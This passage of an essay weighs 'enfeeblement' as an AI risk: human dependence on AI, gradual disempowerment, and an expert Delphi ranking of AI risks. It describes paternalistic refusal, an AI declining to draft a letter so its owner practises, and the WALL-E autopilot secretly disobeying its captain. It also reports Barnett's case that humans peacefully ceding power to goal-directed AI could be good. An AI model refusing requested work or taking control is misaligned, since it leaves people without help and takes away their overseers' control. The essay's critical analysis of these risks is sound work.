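A retired bus driver might let an AI do her tax return, plan her meals and answer her letters so that she can spend the day with her grandchildren and her garden. She knows what she is giving up, and she is happy. The critic says that if everybody lived like that, nothing bad would have happened to anyone, and that calling it a catastrophe holds people to an ideal of curiosity and self-reliance that suits writers and researchers. Other people have built good lives around prayer, family or rest.

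The political form of this objection is liberal neutrality, the principle that the state should not rank ways of life. In one version, the state may not promote the good unless the people under its authority consent. In another, it may not justify its actions by appealing to ideas of the good life that reasonable people dispute. Under the second version, a government could not tax chatbots on the ground that thinking for oneself is nobler, but it could make power companies train staff to restart the grid by hand, because people want electricity whatever else they want. The philosopher John Rawls called such things primary goods, and included rights, liberties and income among them.

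Many defenders of neutrality argue that a state that favours one disputed ideal treats citizens who hold another as less worthy of respect. Perfectionists reply that respect is due to people, not to every opinion they hold. A government that gives its reasons openly respects its citizens by appealing to their judgement. The philosopher Joseph Raz added that many valued parts of a culture would not survive without public support. Raz was a liberal who, as Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, based his case against neutrality on autonomy. Hurka (2021) makes the general point in *Perfectionism* that perfectionism favours liberty if self-direction is among the goods it promotes.

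Even convinced perfectionists accept that, in practice, nobody can force another person to achieve many of the goods they care about, because those goods require people to direct themselves. For example, a council that keeps a library open still cannot make anyone curious.

The critic therefore has a good case against the welfare version as a basis for public policy. Anyone who wants governments to prevent enfeeblement because idle lives are bad has to refute hedonism and desire theories of welfare, and then show that a state may act on the result. A government could accept the control version without settling either question.

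### *WALL-E* and the fear of dependence

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare enfeeblement to the film *WALL-E* (2008), in which humans have spent 700 years on a cruise ship run by a corporation. They have become too fat to walk, and they float about on chairs, watching screens and sipping cupcakes from cups. The comparison shows what people find repellent about enfeeblement, but it is not evidence of what would happen.

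In Slate's *Fat-E*, Daniel Engber argued that the satire in *WALL-E* works only for viewers who believe that fat people are weak-willed, indolent and stupid. He also cited research that genes explain up to 80% of the variation in human body weight. A reply in Grist pointed out that this figure applies to people living in the same environment, so it is of little use for predicting how a very different one, such as a ship full of robot waiters, would affect them. Grist is right about the genetics, but Engber's main complaint does not depend on them. The film uses fat bodies as shorthand for ruined minds, so the passengers look contemptible before anyone has explained what is wrong with their lives.

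The film-makers also made the passengers look like infants. *Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* (2013), an essay in a feminist journal, describes them as "blissfully unaware of their tragic dependency". According to the essay, the film-makers first imagined the passengers as boneless blobs of jelly, found that audiences would not relate to those, and settled on something "like a baby".

Disability writers have long objected to the idea that adults who depend on others are like children. In *Dependency*, Kittay argues that dependence is part of a normal human life. Everyone depends on others at the start of life, and most people do again when they are ill, injured or frail. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), Kittay calls people without disabilities "temporarily abled". People also depend on one another for knowledge, technology and government, and she remarks that we might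 as well complain about depending on air as complain about this.

Kittay draws on work by Nancy Fraser and Linda Gordon, who found that independence was once a status reserved for elites who could command other people's services. A lord who could not cook counted as independent because his cook obeyed him. Disability activists later made a similar distinction when they redefined independence as self-determination instead of self-sufficiency. Ratzka (2003) explains in *What is Independent Living* that independent living means having the same choices and control as everybody else, not doing everything by oneself.

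This is a serious criticism of Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition of enfeeblement, in which humanity both loses self-government and becomes completely dependent on machines. For Ratzka, losing self-government is a harm, but dependence need not be.

Kittay also describes research by the psychologist Margret Baltes on frail older people in supported housing. Some accepted help with tasks they could have managed with great effort, and saved their energy for things they enjoyed more. Kittay calls this "managed dependence", and those who practised it lived richer lives. It is the physical equivalent of cognitive offloading. Baltes distinguished it from learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because nothing they do has a predictable effect. An enfeebled society would be more like learned helplessness.

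The comparison with disability has limits. Kittay accepts that relying on another person or on equipment can leave people frustrated and angry. She also writes that some people cannot direct their own lives and need looking after. But the dependence she describes always involves other people who can act for those who cannot, and a thoroughly enfeebled society would have no such people.

*WALL-E* also contains the control version of enfeeblement. The ship's autopilot refuses the captain's order to return to Earth because the corporation has secretly instructed it never to go back. The captain, who had to ask the computer what Earth was, gets to his feet and switches the autopilot off. The film therefore makes enfeeblement look quite easy to reverse. The loss of control in the film also comes mainly from a disobedient machine, which would have refused a fit, well-read captain as well.

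### Whether contentment settles the matter

The critic's bus driver is happy, and defenders of the welfare version have to explain why that is not enough. The best-known argument they can use is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. If he is right, pleasant experience cannot be all that matters.

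Crisp warns against rejecting hedonism on this basis alone. A hedonist can reply that people distrust the machine because it is useful to believe that novels and friendships have value apart from the pleasure they give. People who believe this lose themselves in them, and so get more pleasure.

The thought experiment also fits enfeeblement only loosely. Somebody on the machine falsely believes that she has written a novel, whereas somebody who asks a chatbot for one knows that she has not written it, and the rest of her life is real. Nozick's point about doing things applies to the chatbot user if she wanted to write, but not if she only wanted something to read. In the experiments on learning, the closest match to the machine is the Turkish pupils who thought they had learned more than they had.

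A stronger reason to doubt contentment is that people's wants often shrink to fit their situation, as when Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Crisp gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He turns down work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what such a life would be like. He gets what he wants, but he might have been better off leaving.

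Never-skilling could put a whole generation in his position. Someone who has never worked through a hard problem cannot know whether she would have found it satisfying. John Stuart Mill thought that people who have experienced two pleasures are best placed to compare them. By that test, the veteran translator who now corrects machine drafts is a competent judge of whether the old work was better, but her apprentice is not. After a few generations of delegation, nobody would be qualified to make the comparison.

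But people who already have skills may have adapted too. They grew up in a world that rewarded effort, and some of their pride in hard work may be a way of accepting that they had no choice. Some people also choose odd lives with full knowledge. Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that, if she is not neurotic, this is the best life for her. Adaptive preferences are therefore a reason to let people try the alternative before treating their contentment as decisive, but they do not show that people who had tried it would choose effort.

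Krook (2025) takes a harder line in *When Autonomy Breaks*. He imagines an AI that is far cleverer than people and acts in their interests, so that people only get worse results by deciding things for themselves. Humanity ends up in something like a conservatorship, in which a guardian legally decides for an adult who cannot. Krook calls this an existential risk even though the guardian is kind. To the reply that people would be happy, he answers that American slave owners said the same of the people they enslaved. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that Northerners mistook slaves' singing for a sign of happiness, although slaves "sing most when they are most unhappy".

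Douglass's testimony shows that outsiders misread misery as contentment, but not that contentment would be worthless if it were genuine, or if people had freely chosen their situation, which enslaved people had not. Krook's central claim, that losing autonomy is a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate", is a starting assumption, so his paper cannot persuade anyone who doubts it. His remark that citizens without autonomy cannot vote freely is more useful here, because it concerns what happens to a democracy.

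### Lives without necessary work

Some philosophers have asked what a good life would be like if machines did everything useful. John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), welcomes the end of paid work because he considers such work bad for most people. He is more worried about automation in the rest of life, because it could cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. The remedy he prefers is games and virtual worlds, where people could keep practising and achieving things for their own sake. Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), goes further and imagines a "solved world" in which no practical purpose requires human effort. He thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they value for themselves, and purposes they set for themselves.

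Both writers treat the loss of useful work as a problem that people could solve, which makes the welfare version less alarming, but their solutions do little for the control version. A nation of superb chess players and mountaineers would satisfy many objective list theorists, yet it might have nobody who could tell whether its water was safe. A country could also keep competent inspectors and honest elections even if most of its people were bored and spent their days watching television.

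Rousse fears for people's capacity to care, and thinks this danger is more fundamental than either. An AI that removes every ambiguity and always picks the "best" option gives people no chance to practise the skills that make up caring.

Rousse can answer the charge that he is imposing an ideal. He uses "caring" in a morally neutral sense, and points out that drug cartels care about their business just as doctors' charities care about theirs. He doesn't rank ways of life, but worries that people could lose the ability to find any of them worthwhile. They need that ability before they can have an ideal for the state to be neutral about. This answer only partly succeeds, because Rousse also writes that caring makes life worth living, which somebody whose ideal is detachment or quiet enjoyment could reject. His paper includes no measurements, so it describes a possible loss without giving any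 reason to think that it has begun.

Putting a vague concern into words has the clearest political consequences of the skills Rousse lists. He gives the example of the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise a widespread mistreatment and organise against it. People who relied on AI to tell them what was bothering them could still have the vote but struggle to work out what to use it for. AI could also help people express their concerns, and Rousse wants designers to build systems that help users find their own words.

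But his remedy raises the critic's objection again. He discusses the idea that a good carer sometimes acts against a person's immediate wishes to help them flourish, and wants AI to move "from catering to caring". An assistant that refuses to draft a letter because its owner ought to practise is paternalistic, no matter who designed it. The objection is much weaker if the owner can change the setting.

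### When handing over may be right

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that refusing to hand over control to AI that really did pursue human interests could be a grave mistake. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that such AI could be better in every respect. He compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old.

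People already accept this argument in smaller matters. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut still controls her life, and probably has more control over whether she survives. If AI could prevent wars or cure diseases that human governments could not, and people refused its help for the satisfaction of deciding for themselves, some would die whom it could have saved.

The ten-year-old is a poor comparison for a permanent handover, though, because parents decide for a child while she learns to decide for herself, whereas enfeebled people lose that ability. Davidson also expects people to keep their wealth and formal positions of power, and to use them on the advice of truthful AI that explains where their interests lie. Somebody therefore has to understand the explanation, notice if it stops being truthful and be willing to act. If people lost those abilities, they would lose the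 safeguards he relies on, even though no AI had taken anything from them.

Matthew Barnett takes a more radical view in his comments on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that a peaceful loss of human power could be good even if AI systems have goals of their own. He writes that aristocrats lost influence in the Industrial Revolution without necessarily becoming worse off, while most other people gained. He adds that the interests of AI systems may also count. Barnett expects humans to live as retirees do now, on property and investments that the law protects. He notes that any individual is already far weaker than the rest of society and lives safely under its laws.

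In the same discussion, Ian Turner asks how the law would bind machines much smarter than people, and whether chimpanzees could have written a law to keep humans out of their forests. He also points out that if AI earns a better return on capital than people do, it may eventually own nearly everything.

Barnett's analogy has another weakness that bears more directly on enfeeblement. The aristocrats who lost their privileges could still read a contract, hire a lawyer and vote. Retirees can do these things too, and in many countries they vote in large numbers, so politicians protect their pensions. A property right is worth much less to someone who cannot tell whether others have respected it. Barnett's peaceful future therefore also depends on some human competence, unless the machines are so trustworthy that they never need checking.

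### The sceptics' dilemma

A sceptic can now object that the welfare version of the enfeeblement argument rests on a disputed theory of the good, and that the control version seems to rename the danger of losing control of AI, which AI-risk writers already discuss at length. Davidson makes a similar point about gradual disempowerment. He thinks its convincing versions depend either on AI with the wrong goals or on a few humans gathering power, so he regards it as a useful way of looking at those risks rather than as an important risk in its own right.

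The criticism of the welfare version mostly succeeds. A theory can be true even if philosophers dispute it, and someone who gives objective list theory some credence should count the loss of skill as some loss of welfare. But for the argument to work, the loss would have to be large, affect nearly everybody, and not be made up for by friendship, leisure and pleasure. None of the writers who list enfeeblement as a hazard has shown that.

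The criticism of the control version works only in some cases. Consider a town council that pays a company for AI to run its waterworks. The AI does what its owners want, and the council has the legal right to cancel the contract. But no councillor or official can tell whether the safety report is accurate, what a fair price would be, or how another supplier would do the job. The council renews the contract every year because it cannot judge the alternatives. The town has much less control than its legal rights suggest, even though no machine has disobeyed and nobody has seized power.

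The captain in *WALL-E* needs an autopilot that obeys, while the council needs an inspector who understands water. Better alignment would help the captain, but it would help the council only if its AI were also willing to give honest advice against its supplier's interests. The two problems can have the same outcome, which a list of risks should not count twice. But their causes and remedies differ, which is a good reason to keep a name for the council's problem.

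A drawback of this reply is that the control version covers much less than *WALL-E* suggests. It gives the council a reason to employ one or two people who understand water, but not the bus driver a reason to do her own tax return.

### People who did not choose

The control version also answers the charge of imposing an ideal. People with very different ideas of a good life, including people who want an idle one, have a reason to keep the power to change the arrangements they live under. The bus driver, for example, may one day want the AI to stop reading her letters. A neutral state can therefore protect that power without ranking people's lives.

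Political theorists call the harm involved domination, which means being subject to someone's arbitrary power, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master is dominated, because the kindness depends on the master. So is a town whose only water supplier could double the price at will. Lovett and Whitfield argue that freedom as non-domination is compatible with weak forms of both neutrality and perfectionism, so people on either side of that dispute can object to this kind of dependence.

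The critic could suspect that the neutral justification is a pretext, since a government that admired hard work could make everybody study for years and claim that self-government required it. Some defenders of neutrality have anticipated this, and they say the state must not aim to favour one way of life over another, even as a means to a neutral end. A fair test is whether the policy would still make sense to somebody who saw no value in effort. Training inspectors passes easily, and a ban on AI-written poetry fails. Compulsory lessons in weighing evidence probably pass, since every adult can vote.

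The critic's case also rests on free choice, but the people most affected by a lasting loss would not have chosen it. The bus driver can give up a skill for herself, but if everyone in her generation does so and nobody keeps teaching it, her great-grandchildren cannot choose to have it. Their contentment would not show that she chose well for them, any more than the monk's contentment shows that his upbringing was good for him.

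Every generation makes choices for the next, of course. Parents decide which language their children grow up speaking, and nobody thinks that a society must preserve every craft in case somebody wants it. What later people can reasonably ask is that earlier ones do not throw away something valuable when it would have cost little to keep. That can be put as a rule. Let c be the cost to one generation of keeping a skill alive, L the loss to a later generation that needs the skill and lacks it, and p the chance that one will. Keeping the skill is worthwhile if

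p × L > c

If the loss would be 50 times the cost, a chance above 2% is enough to justify the cost. The size of the loss (L) depends on later people's own aims, so the rule does not depend on anyone's view of the best life. It gives a strong reason to preserve the ability to audit an AI system or run a waterworks without one, and hardly any reason to preserve shorthand. It also doesn't oblige the bus driver to learn these skills, provided that enough other people are willing to learn them for pay.

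## Where enfeeblement should rank among AI risks

Enfeeblement belongs on a list of AI risks if it could plausibly do serious harm, and none of the objections so far rules that out. Ranking it is harder but necessary, because money a government spends on preventing enfeeblement can't be spent on preventing engineered pandemics.

The comparison depends on five criteria. Probability is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period, and severity is how bad it would be. Permanence determines whether a catastrophe is also existential. Neglect matters because the tenth researcher on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth. A risk is distinct if it adds harm that other entries on the list do not already cover. Risks often rank high on some criteria and low on others. A large asteroid strike would be extremely severe, but it is very improbable and astronomers already watch for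 it, so few people would make it their top funding priority.

### How 272 experts ranked AI risks

The MIT group behind the AI Risk Repository first collected risks without ranking them, then later asked experts to compare them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results of this Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The group recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

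The experts worked through the repository's 24 subdomains but rated severity only in those where they claimed expertise. For each subdomain they rated, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations take cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

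Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the centralisation of power at 18.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, only five domains stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

Of the two domains closest to enfeeblement, "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th of the 24 by average severity, and "Loss of human agency and autonomy" was not among the five most severe. Neither was among the five domains that stayed above 10% with mitigations, so the panel put both between 5% and 10%, compared with 12% for weapons and cyberattacks.

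Overreliance ranked much higher, at eighth, when all 272 experts chose the three domains that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may react to whatever is most prominent outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale does not fully capture.

A low average also doesn't show how the forecast spreads probability across levels of harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score is an average of five levels, numbered 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm therefore scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophes would rank the second far above the first.

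### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democratic norms and loss of privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, experts had to use the highest level that any one kind reached. A risk was therefore catastrophic if it reached the top level in a single column, however mild it was in the other nine. Suppose that a risk has three independent routes to the top level, each with a 4% chance. The chance that at least one of them leads there is

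1 − 0.96³ ≈ 0.115

or 11.5%, which is enough to put the risk above the 10% line.

The routes to the top level also differ greatly. For democratic norms, the top level is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". For financial loss, it starts at $100 billion, about a thousandth of annual world output. Saeri and colleagues concede that such levels may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

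One participant, commenting on overreliance, mentioned lawyers who had filed briefs containing material an AI had made up, and thought one such case could easily cost $10,000. Ten million mistakes of that size by 2030 would cost $100 billion and count as a catastrophe, even though no country would have lost the ability to run itself.

The intangible-harm clause is reasonable, because without it a worldwide dictatorship that killed few people and cost little money would hardly count. But the clause also raises the probabilities and makes them harder to interpret, since one expert's 10% could refer to mass death and another's to the decay of elections.

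The scale also helps enfeeblement's ranking less than one might expect. None of its ten columns measures skill or judgement, so an enfeebled society would score on it only once something else failed, such as its elections or its economy. The scale can therefore capture part of the control version of the worry and almost none of the welfare version. Saeri and colleagues add that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching these thresholds than a gradual social change doing so, which could lower the ranking of slow risks.

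The figures may all be too high. Specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their peers, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such experts gave much higher odds to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. Forecasting tournaments with a far stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. In a comment on Slattery's announcement of the study, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if the question covered all causes instead of only AI. Democracies can decline without AI, so some of the 5% to 10% for loss of agency may be risk that people would face anyway.

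### Why neither domain is the same as enfeeblement

The overreliance domain covers people who trust an AI too much, become emotionally dependent on it, or use it in situations it is unfit for. This includes someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice during a heart attack, whether or not she has lost a skill.

Loss of agency is closer, but enfeeblement is only one of several outcomes in its definition, which also covers AI systems that take decisions away from people without weakening their mental abilities. In the Center for AI Safety's account, the disappearance of people's economic role is one of the main causes of enfeeblement, but it falls under the separate domains of unemployment and the devaluation of human effort.

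The experts' comments show that they interpreted "loss of agency" differently. One gave it a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, because of gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of present values. Another considered people who rely on AI for emotional support, and feared a rise in suicides. The panel's average therefore combines judgements about different risks.

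The five-year horizon matters at least as much. If enfeeblement takes two generations, it will barely have begun by 2030, and an expert who considers it the most serious danger of the century could still give it a low score. The ranking is therefore decent evidence that specialists do not expect an enfeeblement catastrophe soon, but very weak evidence about the longer run, which Russell and the Center for AI Safety were writing about.

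The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses risks to human autonomy without ranking them. It classes them as systemic risks, along with effects on the labour market, and classes loss of control over AI as a malfunction. Its concerns about autonomy are mostly near-term, and include early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. These concerns support taking dependence seriously as a harm, but they are not an argument that dependence could end in catastrophe.

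### The case for a low rank

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone slowly loses power even though researchers have solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power in a few hands or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson's ratio is a guess, but it fits his sensible argument that people would have the time and the motive to respond. Lasting enfeeblement is only one way everybody might lose power, so on his view it should be even less likely. His comparison doesn't cover a severe but temporary loss of skill, which could be a catastrophe for the people living through it without disempowering their descendants.

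The next argument for a low rank is that enfeeblement counts the same harm twice. Suppose that a company gradually takes over a country's administration because no official can do the work any more. A list might record this under power centralisation, loss of agency, governance failure and enfeeblement, and the reader would see four dangers where there is one. The repository assigns each documented risk to a single domain, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap and interact. They also warn against concluding that a catastrophe is nearly certain because 18 domains have a chance of at least 10%. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

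1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

If they were all descriptions of one underlying event, it would be 10%.

Whether double counting is a mistake depends on what the count is for. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In ten of them, a small group seizes power permanently, and in three of those ten it succeeds only because voters and officials have lost the judgement to see what is happening. In another future, society declines permanently without anybody seizing power.

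Suppose eleven possible futures end badly, ten because of power concentration and four because of enfeeblement. These figures add up to 14 because three futures are counted under both causes, and removing either cause would have saved them. A government deciding what to prevent should still use ten and four, since stopping seizures of power would save ten futures and stopping enfeeblement would save four.

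This example matches Davidson's ratio, with ten futures lost to a power grab and one to a decline that affects everybody. Yet preventing enfeeblement is worth four-tenths as much as preventing every seizure of power, not the one-tenth you would expect from the ratio alone. The critic is right that enfeeblement adds little to the total risk once everything else is on the list, but that doesn't show that working on it would achieve little.

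Critics also worry that talk of a distant catastrophe takes attention from harms people suffer now. Ananya Karanam of University College London describes a survey in which only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Larger shares named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Karanam uses the survey to counter media hype about existential risk.

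The objection has less force against enfeeblement than against a machine takeover, because the early signs of enfeeblement are already harmful. A school that makes pupils do some mathematics without a chatbot helps them even if civilisation was never at risk. Calling enfeeblement catastrophic is more likely to damage credibility. If campaigners describe worse exam results as a step towards the end of self-government and self-government survives, people may dismiss both the exam results and the next warning.

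### The case for a higher rank

Chalkidis and Søgaard counted 10 papers on cognitive and mental-health threats among 18,000 from 2025. Even if the category could be drawn differently, that is very little work on a danger that experts rank eighth among their worries.

Neglect can justify more research on a problem even if it is less important than others. Suppose that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, a common way to model diminishing returns. One more researcher then adds an amount proportional to

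importance / number of researchers

Suppose biological weapons have an importance of 50 and 500 people working on them, while enfeeblement has an importance of 2 and ten people working on it. If the next person's contribution is the importance divided by the number of people already working on the problem, it is 0.1 for biological weapons and 0.2 for enfeeblement. With these invented numbers, enfeeblement is 25 times less important but still the better place for the next researcher. Someone with 300 researchers to assign, however, should send most of them to biological weapons.

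The count overstates the neglect somewhat, since psychologists, doctors and teachers publish relevant work elsewhere, including the experiments on fractions and colonoscopy. Neglect also doesn't show that a risk is likely. For example, few people study the danger of enfeeblement by pocket calculators, and it probably doesn't warrant more study.

A stronger reason to rank enfeeblement higher comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Her *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, causes the catastrophe. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions from AI interact over time and weaken a society's resilience, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

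If Kasirzadeh is right, scoring dangers one by one will miss part of the risk. Each disruption might score low because it could not ruin a society alone, and the final shock might score low because a healthy society would survive it. Enfeeblement fits this account well because it is slow and mainly weakens people's ability to respond. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* describes gradual disempowerment similarly, as a danger in which "no single change appears catastrophic".

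But the account has to show that the damage accumulates, and societies can repair such damage. A country might lose some skills to AI in one decade and regain them in the next by introducing licensing rules. One of the Delphi experts described overreliance as silent, self-reinforcing and very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. The account needs a claim like this, but the evidence for it is mostly the knowledge-collapse model and a few short experiments. Kasirzadeh gives a reason not to dismiss risks merely for being slow, but any particular slow risk still needs evidence that its effects last.

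### Enfeeblement as a risk factor

In the ARCHES report, Critch and Krueger take a position between these two cases. They treat enfeeblement as a risk factor, so in their view even a temporary loss of skill can do lasting damage if it coincides with an emergency.

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a grave emergency this century, and a society that mishandles it suffers a permanent disaster. The society's AI gives good help in 90% of emergencies and fails or misleads people in the other 10%. The table gives the chance of mishandling the emergency.

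| Society | AI helps | AI fails or misleads | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI, skills kept | 6% | 10% | 6.4% |
| AI, skills lost | 6% | 40% | 9.4% |

Losing the skills raises the overall chance of mishandling by 3 percentage points. If there is a 25% chance that the society will have lost them when the emergency comes, the added risk of permanent disaster is

0.25 × 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.003

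or 0.3%. Now suppose that the direct risk, in which the society simply declines and never recovers, is 0.1%. On that figure alone, enfeeblement would rank below any danger with a 0.2% chance of causing a permanent disaster. Once the indirect risk is included, its total is 0.4%, and it ranks above that danger. Three-quarters of the total comes from making another disaster more likely.

The table also contains the best reply to the risk-factor argument. The society that has lost its skills handles emergencies slightly better than one with no AI at all, 9.4% against 10%. Aviation may be a real case of this, since automation has made flying safer overall even though some pilots have lost some of their skill. A critic could say that enfeeblement is just a drawback of a technology that makes everyone safer.

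That argument works only if a society must choose between AI and no AI. A society can also have the AI and keep the skills, at least among a reserve of specialists, and then its chance of mishandling the emergency is 6.4%. Failing to keep the skills adds the 3 points. This increase depends on how often AI fails in an emergency. If it failed in 1% of cases instead of 10%, the increase would fall to 0.3 points and the added risk to 0.03%, which is less than the direct risk. The added risk would be higher if a failure struck many institutions at once or if the AI itself caused the emergency.

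The risk-factor argument still needs evidence for the second and third steps of the case for enfeeblement, which are that delegation weakens the people who would manage an emergency and that their weakness would change the outcome. The pilots who failed to cross-check their instruments are some evidence for the second step, but there is hardly any for the third.

Many other conditions are also risk factors. Corruption, poor schools and bitter political division all make a society worse at handling disasters, and Critch and Krueger's own list includes reckless races between developers and impaired public discussion. The Delphi panel gave competitive dynamics, the domain nearest to those races, a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. If enfeeblement is a risk factor, it should be weighed against these others, and there is no obvious reason to rank it first. It is especially hard to rank it above races,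 which are already under way, while society-wide enfeeblement is still a forecast.

### A rank that depends on the decision

As a direct cause of existential catastrophe, enfeeblement belongs well below misaligned AI, engineered weapons and the seizure of power by a few people. Its probability is lower in the only explicit estimate, and nobody has shown that the loss would be permanent. As a risk factor, it belongs in the middle of a long list of social conditions, though that placement is quite uncertain in both directions. It should rank higher as a target for a modest amount of new research, because very few people work on it and some of the uncertainty would take little work to reduce.

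The Delphi study does not settle that last question, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which risks would be easiest to reduce. They point out that a moderate risk with an easy remedy may call for a different response from a catastrophic one that nobody knows how to prevent. Keeping a small reserve of people who can do essential jobs unaided, as insurance against enfeeblement, would be easier and cheaper than preventing an arms race between great powers.

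RAND proposes measurements that could move enfeeblement up or down the list. It advises governments and organisations to track how many humans belong to the "decisive coalitions" in each field, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It also wants organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A tax office could test this by switching off its AI for a week. If most offices, hospitals and power companies passed such a drill, enfeeblement would deserve a lower rank than it has on many lists. If staff could not do the work, and did worse with each drill, the case for ranking it higher would no longer depend on invented numbers.
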